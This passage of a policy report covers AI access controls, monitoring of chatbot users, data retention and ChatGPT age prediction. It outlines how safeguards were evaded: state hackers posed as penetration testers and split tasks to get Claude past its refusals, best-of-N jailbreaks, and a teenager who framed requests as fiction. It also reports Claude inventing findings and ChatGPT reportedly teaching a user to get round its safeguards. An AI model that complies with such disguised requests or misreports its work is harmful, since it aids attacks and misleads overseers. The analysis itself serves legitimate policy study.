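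This rule, based on ownership, fits the danger better than one based on citizenship. A government can press a parent company to give orders to its subsidiary, but citizenship alone gives it much less control over someone living abroad. Ownership is also easier to check, because Anthropic only needs to look at each business customer once, without learning every employee's nationality. The rule was also public, so customers could find out whether it applied to them.

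The ownership threshold still excludes some companies it should cover and covers some it should exclude. A company falls below it if a Chinese investor holds 45% of the shares, even if that investor has most of the votes, while a subsidiary just above it may make nothing more sensitive than video games. The threshold is harder to apply to chains of companies. If a Chinese parent owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a software firm, the parent controls both, but its share of the software firm is only 36%. Anthropic therefore has to look at who controls a company as well as at the percentages. A military intelligence service could also get around the threshold by setting up a company with a friendly local owner.

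Nationality and ownership are more useful when a company or government is vetting a few people for something very dangerous. If a team will use Mythos to attack power grids, it is reasonable to ask who owns the firm and whether a foreign state has leverage over anyone in it. Investigators can then weigh the answers against everything else they know about the applicant. With Fable 5, the government decided who could use a mass product based on one fact about each person, and had no time to weigh that fact against others.

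### The effect on allies

The order made no exception for allied countries, so as written it excluded the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had found some of the most useful evidence about Fable 5's weaknesses. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, because evaluators help developers find problems such as jailbreaks.

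The order also delayed defensive work. Anthropic had been planning to extend Mythos to organisations in over 15 countries. On 1 July, after the controls had ended, a European Commission spokesperson said the EU was still discussing access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

That is a strange result for a policy meant to protect the United States, because American companies depend on software that people in other countries write and maintain. Daniel Stenberg, for instance, maintains curl from Sweden. When a foreign maintainer fixes a flaw sooner, American users are safer too.

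Allied governments have also noticed that they can lose access to a model overnight. Omran Sharaf, a foreign ministry official in the United Arab Emirates, asked for strategic partners to help set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that stands to gain from such worries, said governments were deciding to work with American suppliers where they could and to "build around what we can't".

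Chinese developers may also gain. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the day of CNBC's report, and it matched or beat Fable 5 on at least one independent benchmark. If a European company can't count on keeping access to an American model, an open-weight model that nobody can switch off becomes more attractive, even if it is slightly worse. The US government, Anthropic and OpenAI would have no say over who uses that model.

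### A government that also uses the model

Moving these decisions from a company to an elected government should make them more accountable, and to some extent it did. Anthropic never had to defend its partner list before a hostile committee, but Kessler had to answer questions about the Lutnick letter at a hearing on his bureau's budget. The bureau wanted $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, so Congress could punish a bad decision by withholding money. In Bovens's terms, Congress was a forum that could demand an explanation and impose consequences.

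Excluded users got much less out of this. Anthropic received the letter privately, and its customers learned the contents because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Legion could at least sue over it, but the government lifted the controls a week later. They had lasted 18 days, which can be long enough to do a lot of damage but too short for a court to rule.

A company left off a partner list is in a worse position. The executive order states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, and the White House says it doesn't approve anyone. The AI company can say it was following the government's wishes, while the government can say the AI company made the choice. Because neither is clearly in charge, the applicant doesn't know whom to ask.

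The government also has its own interests. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported in June that the NSA was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, and under a presidential memorandum of 5 June, national security agencies must make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

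An agency that breaks into foreign computers benefits when their owners don't know about the flaws it uses. If it also helps decide who gets the best tool for finding flaws, it has a reason to keep that tool from some defenders, especially abroad. There is no public evidence that the NSA has withheld access for this reason. The NSA also has a duty to protect American systems, and the executive order set up a clearinghouse to get vulnerabilities repaired faster. But outsiders can't rule out self-interest as the explanation for an access decision when they can't see the reasons for it.

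Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says this made it hard to tell whether the order came from concern about safety or from dislike of the company. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have taken the same action, but points out that a president could secretly give early access to only one political party.

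It proposes a law that would let the president restrict a model temporarily but require disclosure and judicial review. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to make the decisions. That would separate the people who decide on access from those who use the models for spying and war. It seems the more important change, since a court can do little with a decision whose reasons are classified.

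CAISI could take on some of this work because it is a civilian body that already tests frontier models. But days after the executive order, administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

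## Monitoring users: an espionage campaign and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Identity checks and filters control what users can do when they send a request. AI companies also keep records of what people type and search them for misuse, and can ban users or report them to the police based on what they find. In September 2025 Anthropic found hackers using Claude to break into organisations' computers and blocked the hackers' access to Claude. In June 2025 OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT user for violent conversations but had not told the police. Eight months after the ban, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

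### From an automated flag to a human reader

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so software has to screen conversations first. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. When one flags a conversation, trained staff review it alongside the surrounding messages and any earlier pattern of behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for signs of serious real-world harm. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and users can appeal.

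In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic promises business customers limits on who can read their conversations with its strongest models and how long it keeps them. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

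These limits apply to people, while software still scans everything. Users' privacy therefore depends on how often the software flags harmless conversations, because a stranger can read a flagged conversation and it can be kept past the 30 days.

### The fight over zero data retention

Some business customers had zero data retention, which meant Anthropic didn't store their conversations. Anthropic withdrew that option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it launched them on 9 June 2026. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned companies that the change overrode agreements they had already negotiated and that they couldn't opt out. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

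Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In a *best-of-N jailbreak*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record can't connect them. Similarly, when criminals use a company's stolen login, their requests may look odd only when compared with the company's usual ones.

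Banks, law firms and healthcare providers found this hard to accept, because much of the information they would store with Anthropic belongs to their clients and patients. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the difficulties they raised. They would have to tell all their customers about the new data supplier and update contracts, and some work under strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models.

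Forrester also worried that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had moved closer together, because the White House's voluntary framework used a 30-day period too. The matching number is weak evidence, since the framework lets officials examine a model before release and has nothing to do with reading customers' conversations. But the worry is sound, because a court can order a company to hand over conversations it has stored, but not ones it has discarded.

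Within three months both companies had proposed ways to monitor traffic across many requests without their own staff reading it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing in August, and Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September.

| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who reviews a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
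| Anthropic's default for its strongest models | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys | The customer's staff, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the suspected misuse |

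Anthropic's version should work well against a stolen login or a rogue employee. It would fail if the customer itself were the attacker, because the alert would go to the attacker, so it matters a lot which customers Anthropic accepts. OpenAI's version is safer against this because OpenAI can cut off a customer that ignores an alert. But OpenAI has to judge from a label without seeing the conversation, and a customer that wants to contest the decision may have to hand over the text it was trying to protect.

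Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that regulated firms now have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank can do that. Anthropic designed the system with over 100 companies, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. In late November it was still temporarily offering eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models. Someone who discusses a divorce or an illness with Claude on a personal subscription may care just as much about privacy, but has no comparable option.

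### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Some misuse is visible only in a pattern of use, and Anthropic's best example is a spying operation it detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

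Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked ordinary. Their sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

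The attackers' lie is a good argument for checking who users are, because anyone can claim in a prompt to be a penetration tester. But the paperwork Anthropic now asks of new testing firms would probably have slowed this group, not stopped it, since a state could meet the requirements through a front company. A purpose stated on an application form also proves little unless somebody checks it. The most direct check would be to ask the organisation being tested, which would have exposed this lie immediately.

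The campaign also supports keeping records, since each task looked harmless by itself. It's weaker evidence that Anthropic needed to end zero data retention, because the company caught this group nearly nine months before it changed that rule and didn't say whether any of the accounts involved had zero retention. Some of the break-ins had already succeeded by the time Anthropic understood what was happening, so even monitoring that works may come too late for the first victims.

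Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and gave no evidence for blaming China. It also published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or fingerprints of malicious files, that security teams usually share so others can search their systems for the same intruder.

The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter Claude sessions also took less human time, people accounted for only about 3–5% of the total time, well below the 10–20% Anthropic gives. Anthropic may have measured something other than time, but it didn't say what.

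Some of this has innocent explanations. Victims often want to stay anonymous, and the group mostly used common open-source tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware. But Anthropic also argued that defenders need Claude to defend against such attacks, so it stood to gain from a dramatic story. In its favour, the company volunteered that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance claiming to have logins that didn't work. The general outline is plausible, but readers have to trust Anthropic on the attribution and the percentage.

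### The account OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, before committing suicide. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected and banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without referring it to the police.

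OpenAI explained its decision in a letter dated 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. The company's vice-president of global policy wrote that an automated system had found the account (O’Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

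About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but leadership decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a plaintiffs' law firm, so it has an interest in this version of events.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. Once the attacker's name was public, the company found a second account that its system for recognising banned users had missed.

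Solomon summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February, and ministers left the meeting disappointed by the lack of concrete changes. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Two days later, O'Leary promised in a letter that OpenAI would give Canadian police a direct contact and get better at detecting banned users who come back. O'Leary added that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible and would refer the account to the police if it were discovered now.

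O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining the criteria "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before 10 February, OpenAI could have rechecked accounts it had banned under the old rule, and it might have found the shooter's in time. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Solomon later said the company had agreed to review old cases, but that OpenAI didn't confirm this when asked.

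In April Sam Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge in a letter, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would place a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies. One advocate warned that the bill's effect will depend heavily on details still to be worked out (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*).

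On 21 September British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California. The province says "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen 2026, in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The case depends on a duty to warn the police, which no court has applied to an AI company (Sharma 2026, in *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet properly judge the province's claim. For it to hold, the police would have had to find the user in June 2025, take the conversations seriously and still be paying attention eight months later. However, American authorities have since charged a man in Washington State with conspiring in the attack, so investigators might have found more than one person's conversations. Documents from OpenAI would help, but The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* that in late October the company was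 challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce them.

OpenAI's failure to report the attacker may not have been its only one. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist who revealed some of the conversations found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get round its safeguards. One victim's lawsuit claims that OpenAI designed its GPT-4o model to accept and elaborate on violent thoughts. If these accounts are right, OpenAI could have reduced the danger without reporting anybody, by building a chatbot that refused more consistently.

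### What a ban can stop

Anthropic's ban took away the tool that was doing most of the hackers' work. OpenAI's ban did little to protect people in Tumbler Ridge, because a shooter doesn't need a chatbot. The attacker, Van Rootselaar, also kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic.

Checking every user's identity would have made those accounts easier to connect. But it would also have required hundreds of millions of people to show an identity document, even for everyday requests such as recipes, so that OpenAI could recognise a small number of banned users.

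The two companies also had different evidence. Anthropic could see an attack in progress and identify organisations to warn. OpenAI had conversations about gun violence, which could have come from a future killer, a novelist or an unhappy teenager who would never hurt anyone. Only the police could have visited the user or checked for guns, so OpenAI could either tell them or do almost nothing.

Monitoring put OpenAI in that position. Because its staff had read the conversations, the company couldn't honestly say it didn't know about them, as a company that never looks could. It had to justify staying silent, and it did so by citing a threshold it had written itself.

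California courts have faced a similar problem with psychotherapists. Since 1976 they have held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. But a therapist has met the patient and is trained to assess them, whereas a reviewer at an AI company is reading a stranger's transcript.

If companies have to report only what they know about, they also have a reason to know less. If courts make OpenAI pay for what its reviewers read and didn't report, the cheapest way to limit its liability is to review fewer conversations. The new systems for business customers already shift some of the responsibility to those customers. When Anthropic's software alerts a bank about one of its employees, the bank has to decide what to do, and Anthropic can say that none of its staff saw the conversation.

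Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring companies to search everyone's conversations, but in the United States that could raise constitutional objections that voluntary monitoring mostly avoids. Civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes called compulsory surveillance "probably a bridge too far for me" in an Al Jazeera article that Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026) reprints. She also said the concern about chatbots helping people commit mass killings was not easy to dismiss.

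### When to call the police

Under its current rule, published in April 2026, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations suggest "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The rule can apply even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon or a date, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Anthropic also reports users but has published no threshold for doing so, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

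The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI read the conversations. On a strict reading of "imminent", even a reviewer who knew the attack was coming would have had no grounds to report the account in June. Yet OpenAI says its present rule, which still contains the word, would cover the account. Either OpenAI now uses "imminent" to mean something much looser than "soon", or the conversations contained more than it has disclosed. Users can't tell which from the published rule, so they don't know what would get them reported.

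Most of the pressure is to report more. OpenAI employees have raised alarms about violent threats the company didn't pass on, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 2 May cited by AI Law Wiki (2026). Lawyers for the victims' families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", as The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* reports.

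That would be a real difficulty, whoever said it. Suppose OpenAI finds 5,000 such accounts a year and five of their users would go on to attack someone. If it reports them all, 999 of every 1,000 reports will be about people who would not have attacked anyone, for the same reason that most cybersecurity flags are wrong.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do with a report. They can compare it with information OpenAI doesn't have, such as gun licences and earlier calls to the same address, and drop most cases without contacting the person. Finding one attacker might justify a thousand such checks, but not a thousand visits by armed officers, especially since some could end in violence.

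American law requires OpenAI to report apparent child abuse images, and the company made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. A reviewer who finds such an image already has evidence of a crime, whereas one who reads a violent conversation usually has to guess what the user will do.

Anthropic's reports to the police show how uncertain those guesses are. In August 2026 it reported a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to own a rifle. The man told a newspaper he was joking, and the police did not charge or detain him. Anthropic also gave the FBI messages and data from a user in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters. South Korean police found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*.

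A case in Florida looks more serious. Anthropic's reviewers reported a woman who had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned getting a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Deputies arrested her on a felony charge. Hers was at least the third Claude conversation to reach the police since August.

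We can't conclude much about accuracy from these cases. A man who says he was joking may have been serious, a threat may be real even if a search finds no weapons, and an arrest isn't a conviction. In two of the three cases, the user had threatened Anthropic itself. Any company would report a threat to its own staff, so the test of Anthropic's rule is whether it would take the same words as seriously if they concerned an ex-wife or a school. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this without a published threshold.

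The Florida woman apparently used Claude as a kind of diary, and many people likewise tell chatbots things they would never say aloud. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes how furious many users were when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might report threats. Nobody seems to have measured how many people have since changed what they type.

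If monitoring deters many people from confiding in chatbots, it could make everybody less safe. Somebody with violent thoughts who stops confiding in a chatbot no longer gets its suggestions to seek help, and the company gets no warning. People who write about violence for good reasons could also stop doing so. Fazl Barez, a researcher at the University of Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. His examples were a crime writer and a student working on dangerous pathogens.

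When companies report users, the police can also receive conversations that they would normally need legal authority to read. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI gives officials user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. But its software scans conversations without any prior suspicion of a particular user, and its staff can send the police what they find without a judge agreeing that there was a good reason to look.

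Reporting users to the police may be justified when a life is at stake, but somebody outside the company should be able to see how often it happens and how often it is a mistake. OpenAI promised Canada more transparency about these reports. It has published the number of government requests it received in the first half of 2026, including 146 for the content of conversations and 28 in emergencies, but these figures cover only what officials asked for. To judge the reporting rule, outsiders would need to know how many people OpenAI reported on its own initiative and in how many of those cases the police found nothing to worry about.

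## Age prediction in ChatGPT

Since January 2026, OpenAI has used software to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, and it gives those accounts a more limited version of the chatbot. The limits are mainly meant to protect the teenagers themselves, whereas OpenAI reports violent users to the police to protect other people. Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers also get the limited version until they prove their age.

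### The lawsuits behind the policy

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could ask to see your ID* describes the growing pressure the case put on the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers*, lawsuits also accused the chatbot makers Replika and Character.ai of promoting self-harm or exposing teenagers to sexualised conversations.

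Altman (2025) set out OpenAI's response on 16 September in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. For example, he said ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but shouldn't discuss suicide with a teenager even for a story. Adam had reportedly got past ChatGPT's refusals by saying he was writing a story. Altman added that OpenAI might ask for identity documents in some cases or countries, which he called "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff".

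Seven more lawsuits over psychological harm followed in November (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). Six were on behalf of adults, whom even a perfect age check wouldn't have protected.

OpenAI began testing age prediction on consumer accounts in December and announced the general rollout on 20 January 2026. It promised to extend the rollout to the European Union "in the coming weeks", but Notebookcheck found that promise still on OpenAI's help page on 18 August. By November the page had instructions for users in Italy, which suggests the rollout had reached at least part of the EU.

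### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use it over time and what age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much weight each signal gets. The software might mistake an adult who has gone back to school for a teenager, or fail to identify a teenager using a parent's old account.

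OpenAI's original plan, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), admitted that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. OpenAI would therefore give people the under-18 version of ChatGPT whenever it wasn't confident of their age or had incomplete information. It repeated this rule in January, but its current help page doesn't mention it.

Teenagers' accounts get less graphic violence, less content that promotes extreme dieting or dangerous viral challenges, and no sexual, romantic or violent role play. In January OpenAI also listed depictions of self-harm among the restricted content. In August it added study tools and break reminders and named the package ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that the chatbot shouldn't encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to a teenager's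 can manage some settings and get alerts in certain high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations.

An adult can restore full access through Persona, the company that also checks identities for OpenAI's security programme. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. Once it confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops estimating that person's age.

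In January OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to verify their age. By November the option was no longer available to every account. Users whom the software moves from the adult to the teen version can still verify their age at any time, but others have to check whether their account is eligible.

Adults don't see the option to verify their age in their settings if OpenAI already treats them as adults. Those who would rather show a passport once than have OpenAI keep analysing their habits may therefore be unable to, although they can email an objection.

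### Missed teenagers and misplaced adults

The only known error rate comes from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At one point, OpenAI's system classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the around 100 million users under 18 each week. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

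OpenAI hasn't published how often the system mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults got stuck in the teen version and didn't want to give up more privacy to get out. For illustration, if ChatGPT had 1 billion weekly users, 900 million of them adults, wrongly flagging 1% of the adults would put 9 million people in the teen version.

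Even so, if the software caught 88% of minors, about nine in ten of the users it flagged would be minors. The share is this high because about a tenth of ChatGPT's users are under 18, whereas attackers are rare among the users screened by Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Finding teenagers who lie about their age is harder than avoiding false flags.

Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 when signing up gets the protections automatically, so age prediction helps only by catching teenagers who claim to be adults. The 12% miss rate may understate how often it missed them. If half of all minors had given their real age and the system had recognised every one of them, it would have missed 24% of the rest.

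In October 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

Real teenagers' accounts may provide months of evidence that the test accounts lacked. But OpenAI had said it would choose the safer version when it had incomplete information, and that rule seems clearly to cover a new account whose user claims to be 13. Either OpenAI no longer follows the rule or it relies heavily on the date of birth a user enters.

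The institute, which is part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media and gets some of its money from AI companies, also tested accounts with the teen protections. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role play. But it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it, and parents got alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

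In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026), experts said that OpenAI must prove it can be trusted. According to Proton, which sells privacy software, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media welcomed OpenAI's commitments but wanted evidence that they work. If the protections often fail, adults are giving up privacy for a much smaller benefit than OpenAI claims.

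### The risks of selfies and identity documents

A selfie is less intrusive than a passport, but software that estimates age from a face is more accurate for some people than for others. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs. Their error rates were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's, and accuracy also varied with age and region of birth. On a large set of visa photographs, the average error was about three years.

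A three-year error in estimating age makes no difference to a 45-year-old but could cause a 19-year-old to be classified as a minor. Young adults are therefore more likely to need an identity document to correct a mistake, and those without one may have no way to do so.

These results are for estimating age from faces, whereas ChatGPT first analyses users' behaviour. OpenAI hasn't published error rates for different groups of users, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT wrongly flags some groups, such as students or people writing in a second language, more often than others.

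Collecting identity documents creates a different problem, because the documents can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents by attacking a customer-service contractor. The contractor had the photographs because it handled appeals about users' ages, so the breach exposed people who had disputed Discord's decision about their age. Many of them were presumably adults whom Discord had wrongly restricted.

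Persona deletes ChatGPT users' selfies and documents within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them, which reduces the danger considerably. If half of the 9 million misplaced adults in the earlier illustration verified their age, evenly over a year, Persona would accumulate images of 4.5 million people if it kept everything. With weekly deletion, it would have images of only about 87,000 people at any time. That is still more people than the Discord breach affected, and a thief who went unnoticed for months could copy each new batch.

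Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* reports that Persona also serves Roblox, Reddit and Substack, and took part in a Discord experiment. A single specialist company may protect images better than many separate websites would, but a serious breach there could affect users of all those sites. The article also criticises OpenAI for calling the process "identity verification" without saying plainly that it involves biometrics.

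OpenAI could at least learn less about the user from each check. It receives the user's date of birth or an estimated age, but if the user is an adult, it needs to know only that.

### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic limits its consumer version of Claude to adults and has no teen version. The company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, according to its *Age assurance on Claude*. The owner can get the account back by passing an age check run by another company, Yoti.

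The AI Downside's *'I'll Simply Cancel'* (2026), relying on a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reported on 11 September that Anthropic had stopped serving minors that week. But Anthropic's terms already required users to be at least 18 in June, and the company had described the Yoti check in May.

Anthropic also checks identities for reasons other than age. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. These are the main differences from the age checks:

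| | OpenAI's age check | Anthropic's age check | Anthropic's identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking company | Persona | Yoti | Persona |
| What the user provides | Live selfie, identity document or both | Selfie, identity document or Yoti's digital ID | Physical identity document, sometimes with a live selfie |
| What the AI company gets | Date of birth or estimated age | Pass or fail | Access to records on Persona's platform when needed |
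| When the images go | Within seven days | As soon as the check is over | When Anthropic's retention limits require it |

Anthropic changed its privacy policy in July to cover identity documents, selfies and a template of the user's facial geometry. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the change concerned a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change raised concerns about biometric data.

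Anthropic's age check exposes less data than OpenAI's, but a mistake restricts the user more. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can still use ChatGPT for most work, but loses their whole Anthropic account until Yoti confirms their age.

Excluding minors also doesn't stop them from using AI. Anthropic lets other organisations build products for minors with Claude if they add suitable safeguards, so a 15-year-old might still use it through a school's app. Others may turn to open-weight models, which have no account to check and may have no protections for teenagers. One adult on Hacker News said he would switch to open-weight models if Anthropic asked for his identity document.

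### Who bears the cost of protecting teenagers

Paternalism is easiest to defend when it applies to children. Even John Stuart Mill, who opposed it for adults, made an exception for the young. OpenAI points to research showing that teenagers differ from adults in impulse control, risk perception, emotional regulation and sensitivity to their peers.

The defence is stronger for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old, but OpenAI gives both the same version of ChatGPT. A serious 17-year-old writer can't get help with a story about suicide until the day they turn 18. Every age limit creates a sudden change like this. Parents usually avoid it by relaxing the rules gradually, and OpenAI could do something similar for older teenagers.

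An adult mistaken for a teenager is restricted only because OpenAI can't reliably tell the two apart. OpenAI doesn't claim that the restrictions are good for her. They limit her to protect other people, much as a filter does when it blocks an honest security researcher.

Child-safety advocates can reply that an adult who has to verify her age loses only a few minutes taking a selfie, while a teenager in danger could lose his life. This is a good argument if verification is quick, secure and open to everyone, and if the teen version protects teenagers, but none of these is certain at present.

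Privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, object that age checks, besides being inconvenient, make anonymous use harder and shut out people who lack the right documents. To find teenagers, OpenAI also has to analyse the habits of hundreds of millions of people, including adults it never flags. Some adults wrongly placed in the teen version will stay there rather than give up privacy to prove their age. OpenAI could not easily tell them from correctly classified teenagers, so its figures could make the system look more accurate than it is.

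OpenAI has a commercial reason to avoid flagging too many adults, since it shows no advertisements on teenagers' accounts. It also planned to sell adults erotica through ChatGPT, which requires a way of keeping teenagers out. Altman announced the feature in October 2025, and OpenAI postponed it indefinitely in March.

Applying some teen protections to everyone by default may reduce the need for age checks. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that by launching a teen version, OpenAI admitted it could make ChatGPT safer for adults and chose not to. He has a point about some protections. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from implying to any user that it has feelings, and let adults who want a more companion-like chatbot turn that behaviour back on. Teenagers who lied about their age would then be safer by default, even if the software took them for adults.

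This wouldn't work for violent or sexual fiction, which many adults have good reasons to write. Treating them all as teenagers would be worse than misclassifying a few. For that kind of content, OpenAI has to either check users' ages or accept that some teenagers will get access.

### Adults in distress

The argument for restricting teenagers because their judgement is still developing could also apply to adults whose judgement is temporarily impaired. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would move some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working out its answer, even if the user had chosen a different model. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was switching them away from GPT-4o, a model many were attached to, without telling them. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name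 the model it was using if asked.

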